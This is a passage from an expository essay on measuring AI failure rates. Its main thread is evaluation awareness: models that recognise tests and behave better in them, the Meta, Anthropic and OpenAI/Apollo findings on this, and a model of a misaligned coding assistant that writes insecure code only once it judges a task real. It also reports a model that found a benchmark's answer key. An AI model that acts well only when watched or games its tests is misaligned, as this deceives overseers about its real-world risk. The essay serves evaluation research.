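(1 − r)p

The test misses 20% of the risk when r = 0.2 and 99% when r = 0.99. The table shows the results for p = 0.01.

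| Share of tests recognised | Measured failure rate | Expected failures in 3,000 tests | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 30 | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 24 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 74% |

More trials don't correct the error. With r = 0.99, three million tests would produce about 300 failures and a 95% interval from roughly 0.00009 to 0.00011. That is a precise estimate of the failure rate in tests, but the rate in real use is about 100 times higher. Adjusting for grouped or repeated tests wouldn't help either, because the error can occur even when all the tests are independent.

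A developer who knew r could correct the measured rate by dividing it by 1 − r. But when r is large, a small error in r changes the corrected rate a lot. If r is between 0.9 and 0.99, the corrected rate is between 10 and 100 times the measured one.

Recognition may also be more common in the tests that matter most. A scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone probably looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet. If rᵢ is the chance that the model recognises test i, and pᵢ is its failure probability in the same situation in real use, the measured rate is

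(1 − r)p − Cov(rᵢ, pᵢ)

where r and p are now averages over the tests. If a model recognises only 20% of tests, but those are the only situations in which it would have failed, the measured rate is zero.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove that an average score can't reveal a gap between a model's behaviour in testing and in real use. One model might always show a behaviour in test-like settings and never in realistic ones, while another shows it half the time in both. If an evaluation mixes the two settings equally, both models score 50%, however many runs it includes. Most evaluations don't include a realistic setting for comparison.

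Goodhart's law applies when developers train a model to do well on such tests. If training reduces the measured failure rate from 1% to 0.2%, this could mean either that the model has become five times safer or that it has learned to recognise 80% of the tests and pass them.

### Stated recognition, actual recognition and changed behaviour

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or recognise one and behave no differently. The r in the formula counts only tests in which the model recognises the test and behaves better as a result, so the share of tests with a written remark can be far above or below r.

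Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, gives figures for stated recognition in Muse Spark, the language model behind the Meta AI assistant. An automated classifier checked the model's reasoning for any suspicion of a test. The report's summary gives the share of samples with such suspicion as 19.8% on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones. A later section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which are roughly the averages of the listed results if every benchmark counts equally. If every sample counts equally, the shares are 9.9% and 1.2%. The public share is lower under this weighting because suspicion was less common on the largest public benchmark. By all of these measures, suspicion was much more common on public tests than on internal ones.

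Meta then compared samples with and without stated suspicion and found a statistically significant difference in behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, though some of the others had no samples with stated suspicion to compare.

| Benchmark and measure | Samples with suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench: rightly declined to answer | 100 of 1,178 | 82% | 57% |
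| CharXiv: invented details of a missing image | 208 of 2,978 | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval: score for obeying the right instructions | 621 of 9,131 | 87% | 82% |

Muse Spark did better in all three when it suspected a test. Meta warns that the suspicion may not have caused the improvement. An obvious trap could both arouse suspicion and be easy to handle correctly. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have had little effect on the averages. On CharXiv, it would have reduced the overall rate of invented details from 32% to about 31%.

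The comparison is much less informative about other behaviour. Only three sycophancy samples contained any suspicion, so the comparison would probably have missed even a large effect. On DeceptionBench, Muse Spark expressed suspicion in 36% of samples, but it deceived in only 1% or 2% of samples whether or not it expressed suspicion. If it also recognised some tests without saying so, those samples were counted as having no suspicion, which would make the measured effect too small. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. Meta says it found no evidence of such awareness in its tests of dangerous capabilities, or of any effect on the results it used to decide whether to release the model.

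Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work in which Anthropic translated this activity into text. Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a destructive-coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so we can't use them to work out what share of recognition goes unstated. A model can also represent a situation as a test without this affecting its behaviour.

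Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence about its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, or take covert actions against their developers' intentions. The models then took fewer covert actions in tests, but also became more aware of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that awareness of testing accounts for at least part of the measured improvement. The experiment doesn't measure the rate of covert actions in real use, because a test with suppressed awareness still differs from real use in other ways.

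Tests that a model recognises can still show what it is able to do. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, it can write one, whatever it suspected at the time. But claims about low failure rates become unreliable when the model recognises the test. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a company's limit for scheming is 10% and the model schemes in 5% of tests. If the rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher, the model appears to meet the limit but schemes 25% of the time.

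### A model that chooses when to misbehave

So far, p has been a fixed number, but a more capable model might choose it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks, releases it only if it writes no insecure code in those tests, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and prefers to write insecure code once released.

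Under the assumptions of a simple safety argument, a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, independently across tasks. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the assistant passes them all, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 50% to about 1 in 23,000.

If the assistant recognises every test, it can behave perfectly in all of them and misbehave after release. A clean test then provides no evidence, and the chance of misalignment stays at 50%.

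If the assistant can't tell tests from real use at all, it has to choose one failure rate for both. Suppose it gains only from insecure code in real use. Its best choice is the p that maximises

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

which is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of insecure programs it then writes. The answer is p = 1/1,001. The assistant passes 37% of the time and then writes about 10 insecure programs. A clean test reduces the chance of misalignment only to about 27%, so the simple argument was far too confident.

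But the rule of three still holds. A thousand clean tests give an upper limit of about 0.003, and the assistant's true rate is 0.001. The mistake in the simple argument was the assumption that a misaligned assistant must have a failure rate of 1%. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, a misaligned assistant would still pass about 37% of the time, but it would write only about one insecure program after release. Realistic tests can therefore limit the damage even when a misaligned model passes them.

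Now suppose that 99% of the tests contain a clue that identifies them as tests, and real tasks never do. By the same calculation, the assistant should behave well whenever it sees the clue and write insecure code in about 10% of other tasks. It still passes 37% of the time, but when it passes, it goes on to write about 1,000 insecure programs. The failure rate is 0.1 in real use but only (1 − r)p = 0.001 in testing, with r = 0.99. The rule of three gives the same limit of 0.003 as before, which is now far too low.

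Clues that a task is real can be worse than clues that it is a test. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain something that no test could contain, and nothing ever reveals that a task is a test. The assistant's best plan is then to behave well until it sees that clue. It passes every test of this kind, however many are run, and then writes about 100 insecure programs in real use. In this model, waiting is the best plan whenever more than about one real task in 1,000 contains such a clue.

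Kovařík and colleagues offer these models as illustrations and warn against treating their results as facts about real systems. For example, a real assistant might write flaws that look like honest mistakes, which testers wouldn't count as evidence of misalignment. The models are most useful for identifying the assumptions behind a safety argument.

### Differences between AI models and Lucas's firms

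Lucas assumed that people optimise, but a system can behave differently during tests without any planning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with evolving digital organisms. The researchers wanted to eliminate those that reproduced too fast, so they measured reproduction during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Training could similarly shape a language model by rewarding good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

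If a model isn't optimising, we can't assume that it will behave better in tests than in real use, or that recognising a test explains every difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention research by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model's sycophancy score differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their input as a question. A model could show this difference without recognising that it was being tested. Recognising a test can also inflate a capability score. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, then found the answer key and used it.

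A model's training data may also include the tests or discussions of them, whereas a firm responding to a new tax doesn't usually have the economist's data. Meta suggests exposure to tests in training as one reason why Muse Spark was more suspicious of public benchmarks than of Meta's internal tests, though the internal tests may simply have been more realistic. Training on a test may teach the model to recognise it, to answer its particular questions correctly, or to behave better in general, and only the last makes the model safer in real use.

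Developers can at least run experiments that economists mostly can't. A model's weights are usually the same in testing and after release, so developers can repeat a task, remove possible clues that it is a test one at a time, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend this kind of audit, using several versions of "realistic" if the model has many kinds of user.

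Lucas argued that governments should follow stable, well-understood rules, because outsiders can predict how people will react to a policy only if both groups have the same view of it. AI testers do almost the opposite, since they mostly try to hide that they are testing. But they may not need to hide that tests exist. In Kovařík and colleagues' model, an assistant that knows it will face 1,000 tests still rarely misbehaves if it can't tell which tasks are tests.

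### Tests built from real use

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like real use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, discusses this and two others: limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing their awareness during a test. It argues that awareness undermines the conclusions people draw from evaluations unless developers adopt such remedies, and that policy could encourage them to do so.

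OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model is a test of this kind. The company found that its models could barely tell the replayed conversations from real use. The models' lower ability to recognise the test may partly explain why the method's forecasts were better than those from OpenAI's older tests, but replayed conversations also contain a more realistic mix of requests, which alone could explain the improvement.

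A test can be realistic even if the model is somewhat suspicious of it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares evaluations with records of models in real deployments, and distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If real users set the same strange tasks, the model will be suspicious in deployment too, so the test still represents real use. An artificial environment is a bigger problem because it makes the model more suspicious in tests than in deployment.

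To put this in numbers, suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test and has the same failure probability in all other cases. If it suspects a test in a fraction r of tests and a fraction d of real uses, then

measured rate / real rate = (1 − r)/(1 − d)

The ratio is 1 whenever r and d are equal, even if both are high. With Anthropic's figures for destructive coding, r is 0.16 and d is at most about 0.01, so the ratio is about 0.85 and the test would underestimate the risk by roughly 15%. This error is modest compared with many others in risk estimates. It would be larger if recognition were more common in the most dangerous scenarios, or if Anthropic's method failed to detect some instances of recognition.

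Replay is easiest for ordinary conversations, where the model only has to write the next response. Replay for an agent that uses a company's files, email and bank account requires a working imitation of all of them, and any missing detail could reveal the test. Real systems may also contain things that a tester can't safely copy, such as valid passwords, and a strategic model could wait for clues like these.

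Some people expect that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect scheming by examining a model's internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues reply that this is speculation about future methods, and that models could adapt to internal checks too. More capable AI should help developers build realistic tests, but it will also be better at spotting small mistakes in them. Kovařík and colleagues leave open which ability will improve faster.

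## Testing for dependence and change

Developers can check some of these assumptions against results they already have. Grouping, runs of failures, drift and a replaced model produce different patterns, so a test that detects one well may miss another.

### Uneven failure counts between scenarios

Suppose a tester runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and 5% of the runs fail. If the runs are independent and equally risky, the number of failures per scenario has a mean of 1 and a binomial variance of

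20 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95

The variance of 50 such counts would normally be between about 0.5 and 1.4. An observed variance of 3 is about nine standard deviations too high, very strong evidence that some scenarios are riskier than others. The usual test statistic is (50 − 1) × 3/0.95, or about 155. By chance, it would exceed 66 only 5% of the time, though that threshold is approximate when scenarios average only one failure each. The tester can check it by randomly reassigning the 50 failures to the 1,000 runs thousands of times and counting how often the variance reaches 3.

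The excess variance also gives an estimate of the intraclass correlation, ρ. Grouping multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + 19ρ. Here the design effect is 3/0.95, so ρ is about 0.11, and the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 317 independent runs. If ρ were only 0.02, this test would miss the correlation roughly half the time, but the design effect would be just 1.4.

Counts may differ between scenarios because some scenarios are harder, or because a server failed while one scenario's 20 runs were in progress. Running all 1,000 runs in random order helps to separate these explanations, because a temporary fault will then affect runs from many scenarios.

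### Failures that follow failures

Suppose 20 of 1,000 trials fail. If the trials are independent, the chance that both trials in an adjacent pair fail is (20/1,000) × (19/999). There are 999 adjacent pairs, so we should expect about 0.4 of them to be double failures. If there are 8, the trials are almost certainly not independent, because independent trials would produce that many less than one time in a billion. The failure rate is 2% in both cases, so a tester who only counted failures would miss the difference.

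Banks use these counts to check their risk forecasts. A bank's 1% value-at-risk is the loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most work on such forecasts checked only how often they failed. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, explains that an accurate forecast must also have independent failures, so yesterday's failure shouldn't help anyone predict today's. Christoffersen's test sorts each trial by the outcome of the one before it. If the first and last of the 1,000 trials pass, the counts are:

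| Previous trial | Next trial fails | Next trial passes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Passed | 12 | 967 | 1.2% |

The test then compares how well two separate failure rates explain the data with how well a single rate does:

LR = 2 × log(likelihood with two rates / likelihood with one rate)

Here LR is 39.6, and independent trials would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

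Malecka (2021) says that this test has become the industry standard. Malecka also says that clustering may matter more in practice than the total number of failures, because several large losses in a row can bankrupt a bank. However, the rules that Campbell describes counted only the total, so a bank could exceed its 1% limit on four consecutive days without its capital requirement increasing, if it had no other failures in the previous 250 trading days.

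The test can miss fairly strong clustering. In one of Campbell's examples, the chance of a failure is 20% after another failure and 4.2% otherwise. With a year of daily data, the test's power (its chance of detecting a real violation) is 56%.

The test also compares each trial only with the one before it. If a service sends requests to ten servers in rotation and one is faulty, the failures will be at least ten trials apart, and the test will find no adjacent pairs. The tester could count pairs of failures ten trials apart instead, but would first have to think of that possibility. Another test, by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier, uses the waiting times between failures to check whether the chance of a failure depends on how long ago the last one occurred. Campbell reports a simulation in which this test detected a bad forecast 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the older test.

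### A change at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a formal version of Keynes's check, which compares estimates from different periods. The statistician fits the equation to the whole record and adds up the squared residuals to get R, then fits it separately before and after the suspected break to get R₁ and R₂. The separate equations always fit at least as well, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

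F = [(R − R₁ − R₂)/k] / [(R₁ + R₂)/(n − 2k)]

where n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in the equation.

A failure rate is the simplest case, with k = 1. Suppose a chatbot fails 12 times in 5,000 trials before an update and 30 times in 5,000 after it. R is 41.82 and R₁ + R₂ is 41.79, which gives F = 7.75. That is above the 1% threshold of 6.63, so there is good evidence that the failure rate rose.

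The threshold is valid only if the tester chose the date without looking at the results. Hansen (1992) warns that a researcher who finds a promising date on a graph may have picked a chance fluctuation. Well-known historical dates can have the same problem. Economists remember the 1974 oil shock as a turning point partly because output slowed afterwards, so they can't use the ordinary test to show that it had an effect. A developer should take the date from the release log and test every update, including those that nobody complained about.

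### A change at an unknown date

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that researchers calculate the statistic for every possible break date and use the largest value. For decades few did, because nobody knew how large that value would be by chance. The standard theory doesn't apply, since the date of a break has no meaning if there was no break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived the distribution of this largest value for a wide class of models.

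Searching the middle 70% of the record for a change in a single failure rate raises the 5% threshold from 3.84 to nearly 9. The chatbot's F of 7.75 is below that, so it is significant only because the date of the update was known in advance. In a seven-coefficient example from Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012), the largest statistic was 27 and the correct p-value was 0.008. Treating the date as known in advance would have given about 0.0003.

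Hansen's 1992 paper describes another test that doesn't require the date of a suspected change. It adds up the equation's errors over time and rejects stability if the running totals move too far from zero. Hansen applied it to US economic growth from 1889 to 1987. The estimated link between one year's growth and the next was −0.12 before 1930, 0.60 from 1930 to 1947, and 0.05 afterwards, but the test found no significant change in it. The variability of growth had also changed. In simulations where both changed, the test rejected stability of the link in 11% of samples, the same as when neither changed. A result of "no significant change" can therefore be very weak evidence of stability, as Lubik and Surico also found when they examined tests of the Lucas critique.

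### The cumulative-sum chart

A safety team usually wants an alarm soon after a change, before the record is complete. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, is suited to this. Suppose a service checks 10,000 uses a week and normally finds 10 failures, and the team wants to know if the average rises to 15. Each week the team adds the number of failures to a running total and subtracts 12.3, resetting the total to zero if it would fall below zero.

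If weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the number 12.3 is (15 − 10)/log(15/10), the count that is equally likely under the two hypotheses, an average of 10 and an average of 15. An alarm level of 17 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000. In the table, the average rises in week 4.

| Week | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.7 |
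| 5 | 17 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 13 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 18 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 15 | 15.3 |
| 9 | 16 | 19.0 |

No single week's count is very unusual, but together the counts raise the alarm in week 9. If the weekly average stays at 10, false alarms will be at least 1,000 weeks apart on average. That guarantee requires the old failure rate to be known and the failures to be independent. Clustered failures make weekly counts more variable, so the chart could raise false alarms far more often.

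Economists have a related test, which Brown, Durbin and Evans published in 1975. Hansen notes that it essentially detects changes only in an equation's constant term. This is a serious weakness for an investment equation, but it doesn't matter for a plain failure rate, where the constant is the only coefficient.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Most of these tests assume that the data are tested only once. If a team repeats a 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, it has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Testing only after the last batch would avoid this, but monitoring is meant to detect problems earlier.

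A test martingale is the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews how to use such bets to test whether data are i.i.d. or exchangeable. The method relies on Ville's inequality, which limits the gambler's luck:

P(capital ever reaches $c) ≤ 1/c

Capital of $100 is therefore evidence against the hypothesis at the 1% level, even if the tester checked after every trial and stopped when the capital was highest.

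Suppose a developer pairs each new trial with one from last month's record and bets only on pairs in which exactly one trial failed. If all the trials are exchangeable, the old trial and the new one are equally likely to be the one that failed, whatever the failure rate is. The developer always bets half the current capital, at even odds, that the new trial failed. A win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it.

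| Trial that failed | Capital |
|---|---|
| (start) | $1.00 |
| New | $1.50 |
| New | $2.25 |
| Old | $1.13 |
| New | $1.69 |
| New | $2.53 |

After 15 wins and 2 losses, the developer would have about $109, more than the $100 needed to reject exchangeability at the 1% level. If the failure rate has quadrupled, about 80% of the bets win, and reaching $100 takes about 25 bets. If it has only doubled, reaching $100 takes nearly 120. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) develops a more general method based on pairs.

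The gambler can't simply bet on whether the next trial will fail, because exchangeable trials can have any failure rate, and odds that are fair for one rate are unfair for another. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that if the bets have to be fair given the full sequence of past data, the gambler's capital can never change. The gambler therefore has to ignore some of the information, for example by looking at pairs.

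In Vovk's approach, a machine-learning algorithm scores how strange each new observation looks compared with the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the gambler bets that some ranks will come up more often than others. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits, $1 grew to about $4.7 × 10^18. When the images were shuffled, the same strategy turned $1 into 1.4 cents. A developer could run this test on users' requests and detect a change in the mix of inputs before the system has any failures.

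The gambler's losses can also delay detection when the data are exchangeable for a long time and then change. A gambler left with 1.4 cents would have to multiply it by about 7,000 to reach $100. Vovk therefore combines the bets with Page's method, which measures the growth of the capital from its lowest recent point. This detects late changes sooner but gives a weaker guarantee, that false alarms are at least c observations apart on average. With 10,000 observations a day, c = 100 could mean a hundred false alarms a day, so c has to be much larger.

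The tester also has to fix the betting rule in advance, because Ville's inequality doesn't apply to a strategy the tester picks as the best of several after seeing the results. On 740 records of absence from work at a Brazilian courier company, Vovk's final capital was 100.5 with one choice of settings and 3,447 with another.

### Comparing a model's outputs

A user who suspects that a provider has changed a model can compare the text it produces, without waiting for failures. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect responses to the same prompts from a trusted reference copy and from the service. They then calculate

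distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the service's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

The similarity of two responses to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The tester uses these similarities to calculate the distance between two samples of responses, which should be close to zero if both samples come from the same distribution. To find out how large the distance could be by chance, the tester can pool the responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate the distance for each split.

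With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect altered models at a 5% false-alarm rate. These models had watermarks or less precise weights, and power was much lower when the loss of precision was slight. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. At their false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test would flag 0.3 services on average if none differed from the reference. Some of the flagged services differed from the reference as much as an entirely different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The team says it shared nothing with any provider before publication.

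Outputs can differ without dishonesty or harm, because providers choose their own temperature settings and add their own instructions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same model could look quite different on different software, even at a reputable provider. It also found that, for smaller models, the power to detect substitution with a less precise version was usually close to 5%, about what a test would achieve by raising alarms at random.

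A dishonest provider could also try to avoid detection by recognising an auditor's unusual queries and sending only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. This is similar to evaluation awareness, except that the provider recognises the test rather than the model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to tolerate legitimate settings while detecting providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each response is to the claimed model:

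z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. An unfamiliar temperature or system prompt shifts z for nearly all responses together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the average z closest to zero. It then counts the responses whose z is still above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

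An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows the audit's power for Qwen3.8-27B with ordinary user settings, by the share of responses that came from another model.

| Substitute model | 5% of responses | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
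| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the same model from different sources, so whether this test detects a substitute can depend on how the company runs it. Doubling the number of requests didn't help in the last case. Two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues' method, had no power against a 10% substitution once their thresholds allowed for the same legitimate settings. *API-TAIL* used its own adaptations of those tests, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to them.

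*KBF* (2026) reports better results from questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 attempted substitutions across 16 services and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged controls. But with only 16 controls, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is still 17%, by the same formula that applies to a chatbot with no failures.

A developer can use these tests to detect that an old failure rate may no longer apply, but not to measure the new one. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming problems. Finding no difference is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a provider's change affects one response in 10,000, a sample of 250 responses has a 97.5% chance of containing no affected responses.

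### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a system is known to fail once in 10,000 trials on average, and a developer wants to know if the rate has doubled. In 100,000 new trials, the expected number of failures is 10 at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If the developer raises an alarm at 16 or more failures, the chance of an alarm is 5% if the rate hasn't changed and 84% if it has doubled. With only 10,000 trials, the expected number is 1 at the old rate and 2 at the doubled rate, and a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would have only a 14% chance of detecting the doubling.

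The test's power depends mainly on the expected number of failures, so rarer failures require proportionally more trials. Detecting a doubling from 1 in a million takes about 10 million trials. If the developer also has to estimate the old rate from a sample, detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 200,000 trials in each period. If the trials are grouped, multiply these numbers by the design effect.

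Banks have the same difficulty with much more common failures. Campbell cites a calculation by Paul Kupiec for a bank whose losses exceed a limit on 3% of days when they are supposed to exceed it on only 1%. A standard test has a 65% chance of detecting this after one year and about a 90% chance after two.

Clustering is easier to detect, provided there are at least two failures. If exactly two of 1,000 trials fail, the chance that they are adjacent is 1 in 500, so an adjacent pair is fairly strong evidence of dependence. A record with no failures can't reveal clustering. The standard count test that Campbell describes is undefined in that case because its formula includes the logarithm of zero, though some versions avoid this.

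### Near misses and continuous scores

Testers can learn more from a record if it keeps information that pass/fail scoring discards. Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 100 and a rating above 95 counts as a failure. If 1 response in 10,000 is a failure but 1 in 100 scores above 80, testers need only about 1,000 trials to detect a doubling in the rate of these near misses. They can also use near misses to detect clustering when there are no failures.

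The gain in power can be modest. Campbell simulated a year of bank trading and compared a test that counted only losses beyond the 1% limit with one that also used less extreme losses. Power rose from 26% to 33% against the worst of three risk models, and from 12% to 15% against another. Campbell also warns that a forecast can be accurate for extreme losses but wrong for moderate ones, in which case the broader test flags an error the regulator doesn't care about.

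Near misses are useful only if their rate rises and falls with the rate of real failures. A new filter might block mildly harmful answers but miss the worst ones, so near misses would fall sharply while the failure rate stayed the same. A developer can check whether the two rates move together for more common types of failure, but the relationship may not hold for rare ones.

### Violations that past data can't reveal

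No test can detect a change that hasn't happened yet or a type of input that nobody has sent. Test results alone also can't show whether a model behaves differently in real use.

A common cause that affects the whole record equally is just as hard to detect. By de Finetti's theorem, a long exchangeable record looks exactly like independent trials at some fixed rate. Suppose a service has a bad day one day in ten. It fails on 5% of uses on bad days and 0.1% of uses on good days. A developer who runs 3,000 trials in one day will probably choose a good day and see about three failures, scattered at random. The trials will most likely pass every test for dependence or change, but the long-run failure rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the measured rate. If the developer instead runs 100 trials on each of 30 randomly chosen days, the chance of missing every bad day falls from 90% to about 4%.

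## Risk bounds that do not assume independence

A developer who can't rule out dependence between trials can still bound the risk, but only by saying which kinds of dependence are possible and how likely they seem. Engineers who assess software for nuclear reactors have worked out one way to do this, and a team from Google and two universities recently did something similar for AI agents.

### The least favourable prior

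A Bayesian assessor needs a prior, but hardly anyone can say how plausible every possible value of p is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

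Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that p is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 70% at exactly 1 in 100,000, because that is the good system most likely to fail a test. It puts the other 30% just above 1 in 10,000, because that is the bad system most likely to pass. If n independent tests all pass, then

confidence = 0.7 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.7 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.3 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

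After 30,000 clean tests, the confidence is 97%. If the assessor had spread the 30% evenly over all values of p above 1 in 10,000, the confidence after the same tests would be more than 99.99%, because most systems with p in that range would have failed early on. But the assessor had no evidence for an even spread, so the extra confidence would come from a guess.

Unlike the 95% in the rule of three, "confidence" here is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's beliefs and the test results.

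### Dependence between successive trials

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, apply the method to doubts about independence itself. They use a model that J. Klotz published in 1973, which has the same form as the earlier example of failures that come in runs. Every trial fails with probability p, but a trial that comes straight after a failure fails with probability λ. The correlation between successive trials is

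(λ − p)/(1 − p)

The trials are independent if λ equals p. Failures cluster if λ is higher, which is positive dependence, and passes and failures alternate more than chance would produce if it is lower. For p to be the same on every trial, a trial that follows a pass has to fail with probability (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The chance that n trials all pass is therefore

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1)

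The table gives this chance for a system with p = 0.0001 and 100,000 tests.

| λ | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 90% |
| 1 | 99.99% |

When p is small, n trials without a failure provide roughly as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent ones. With λ = 1, all the trials have the same outcome, so running more of them adds no information, and the chance that they all fail stays at 1 in 10,000.

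### How a clean record can lower confidence

Salako and Zhao ask the assessor, who doesn't know λ, only how likely positive and negative dependence seem. Their second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023), considers a reactor protection system simple enough that it might contain no faults. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits Bev Littlewood with the idea of such "possibly perfect" software and argues that it links formal verification to claims about reliability.

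In their example the assessor is 70% sure that the system is fault-free and wants to claim that p is below 1 in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also gives a 10% probability to positive dependence. The least favourable prior gives that whole 10% to a system with p just above 1 in 10,000 and λ = 1. That system will pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so after a very long clean record the confidence approaches

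0.7 / [0.7 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)] = 87.5%

and it can't go higher. The table compares this with two other cases. In the middle column the assessor has no doubts about independence. In the last column the doubts are back, but the 70% belief is only that p is at most 1 in 100,000, not that it is zero.

| Clean tests | Possibly fault-free, 10% doubt | Possibly fault-free, no doubt | At best 1 in 100,000, 10% doubt |
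|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 86% | 78% |
| 30,000 | 86% | 98% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 87.5% | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 300,000 | 87.5% | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.5% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

In the last column, confidence peaks after about 29,000 clean tests and then falls sharply. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent trials has about 1 chance in 22,000 of passing a million of them. The worse system with λ = 1 is almost certain to pass, so it becomes the better explanation of the record. In the first paper, Salako and Zhao prove that confidence goes to zero in this way whenever a continuous prior gives positive dependence any probability.

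The last column applies to most AI. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect driverless car software to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same is surely true of language models.

This counterintuitive result can arise in ordinary ways. The test inputs may all be easier than real ones, or the oracle, the part of the test that decides whether an answer is right, may miss failures. For example, an AI judge that doesn't recognise a certain kind of harmful answer would pass every answer of that kind, even in a million trials.

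I would not read too much into the fall to zero, though.

This result depends on the least favourable prior assigning all the dependence to bad systems. If good and bad systems are equally likely to have dependent tests, confidence in the last column's case rises to about 93% after 50,000 clean tests, then falls back to its starting value of 70%. It falls only because a very long clean record is evidence that the tests were uninformative.

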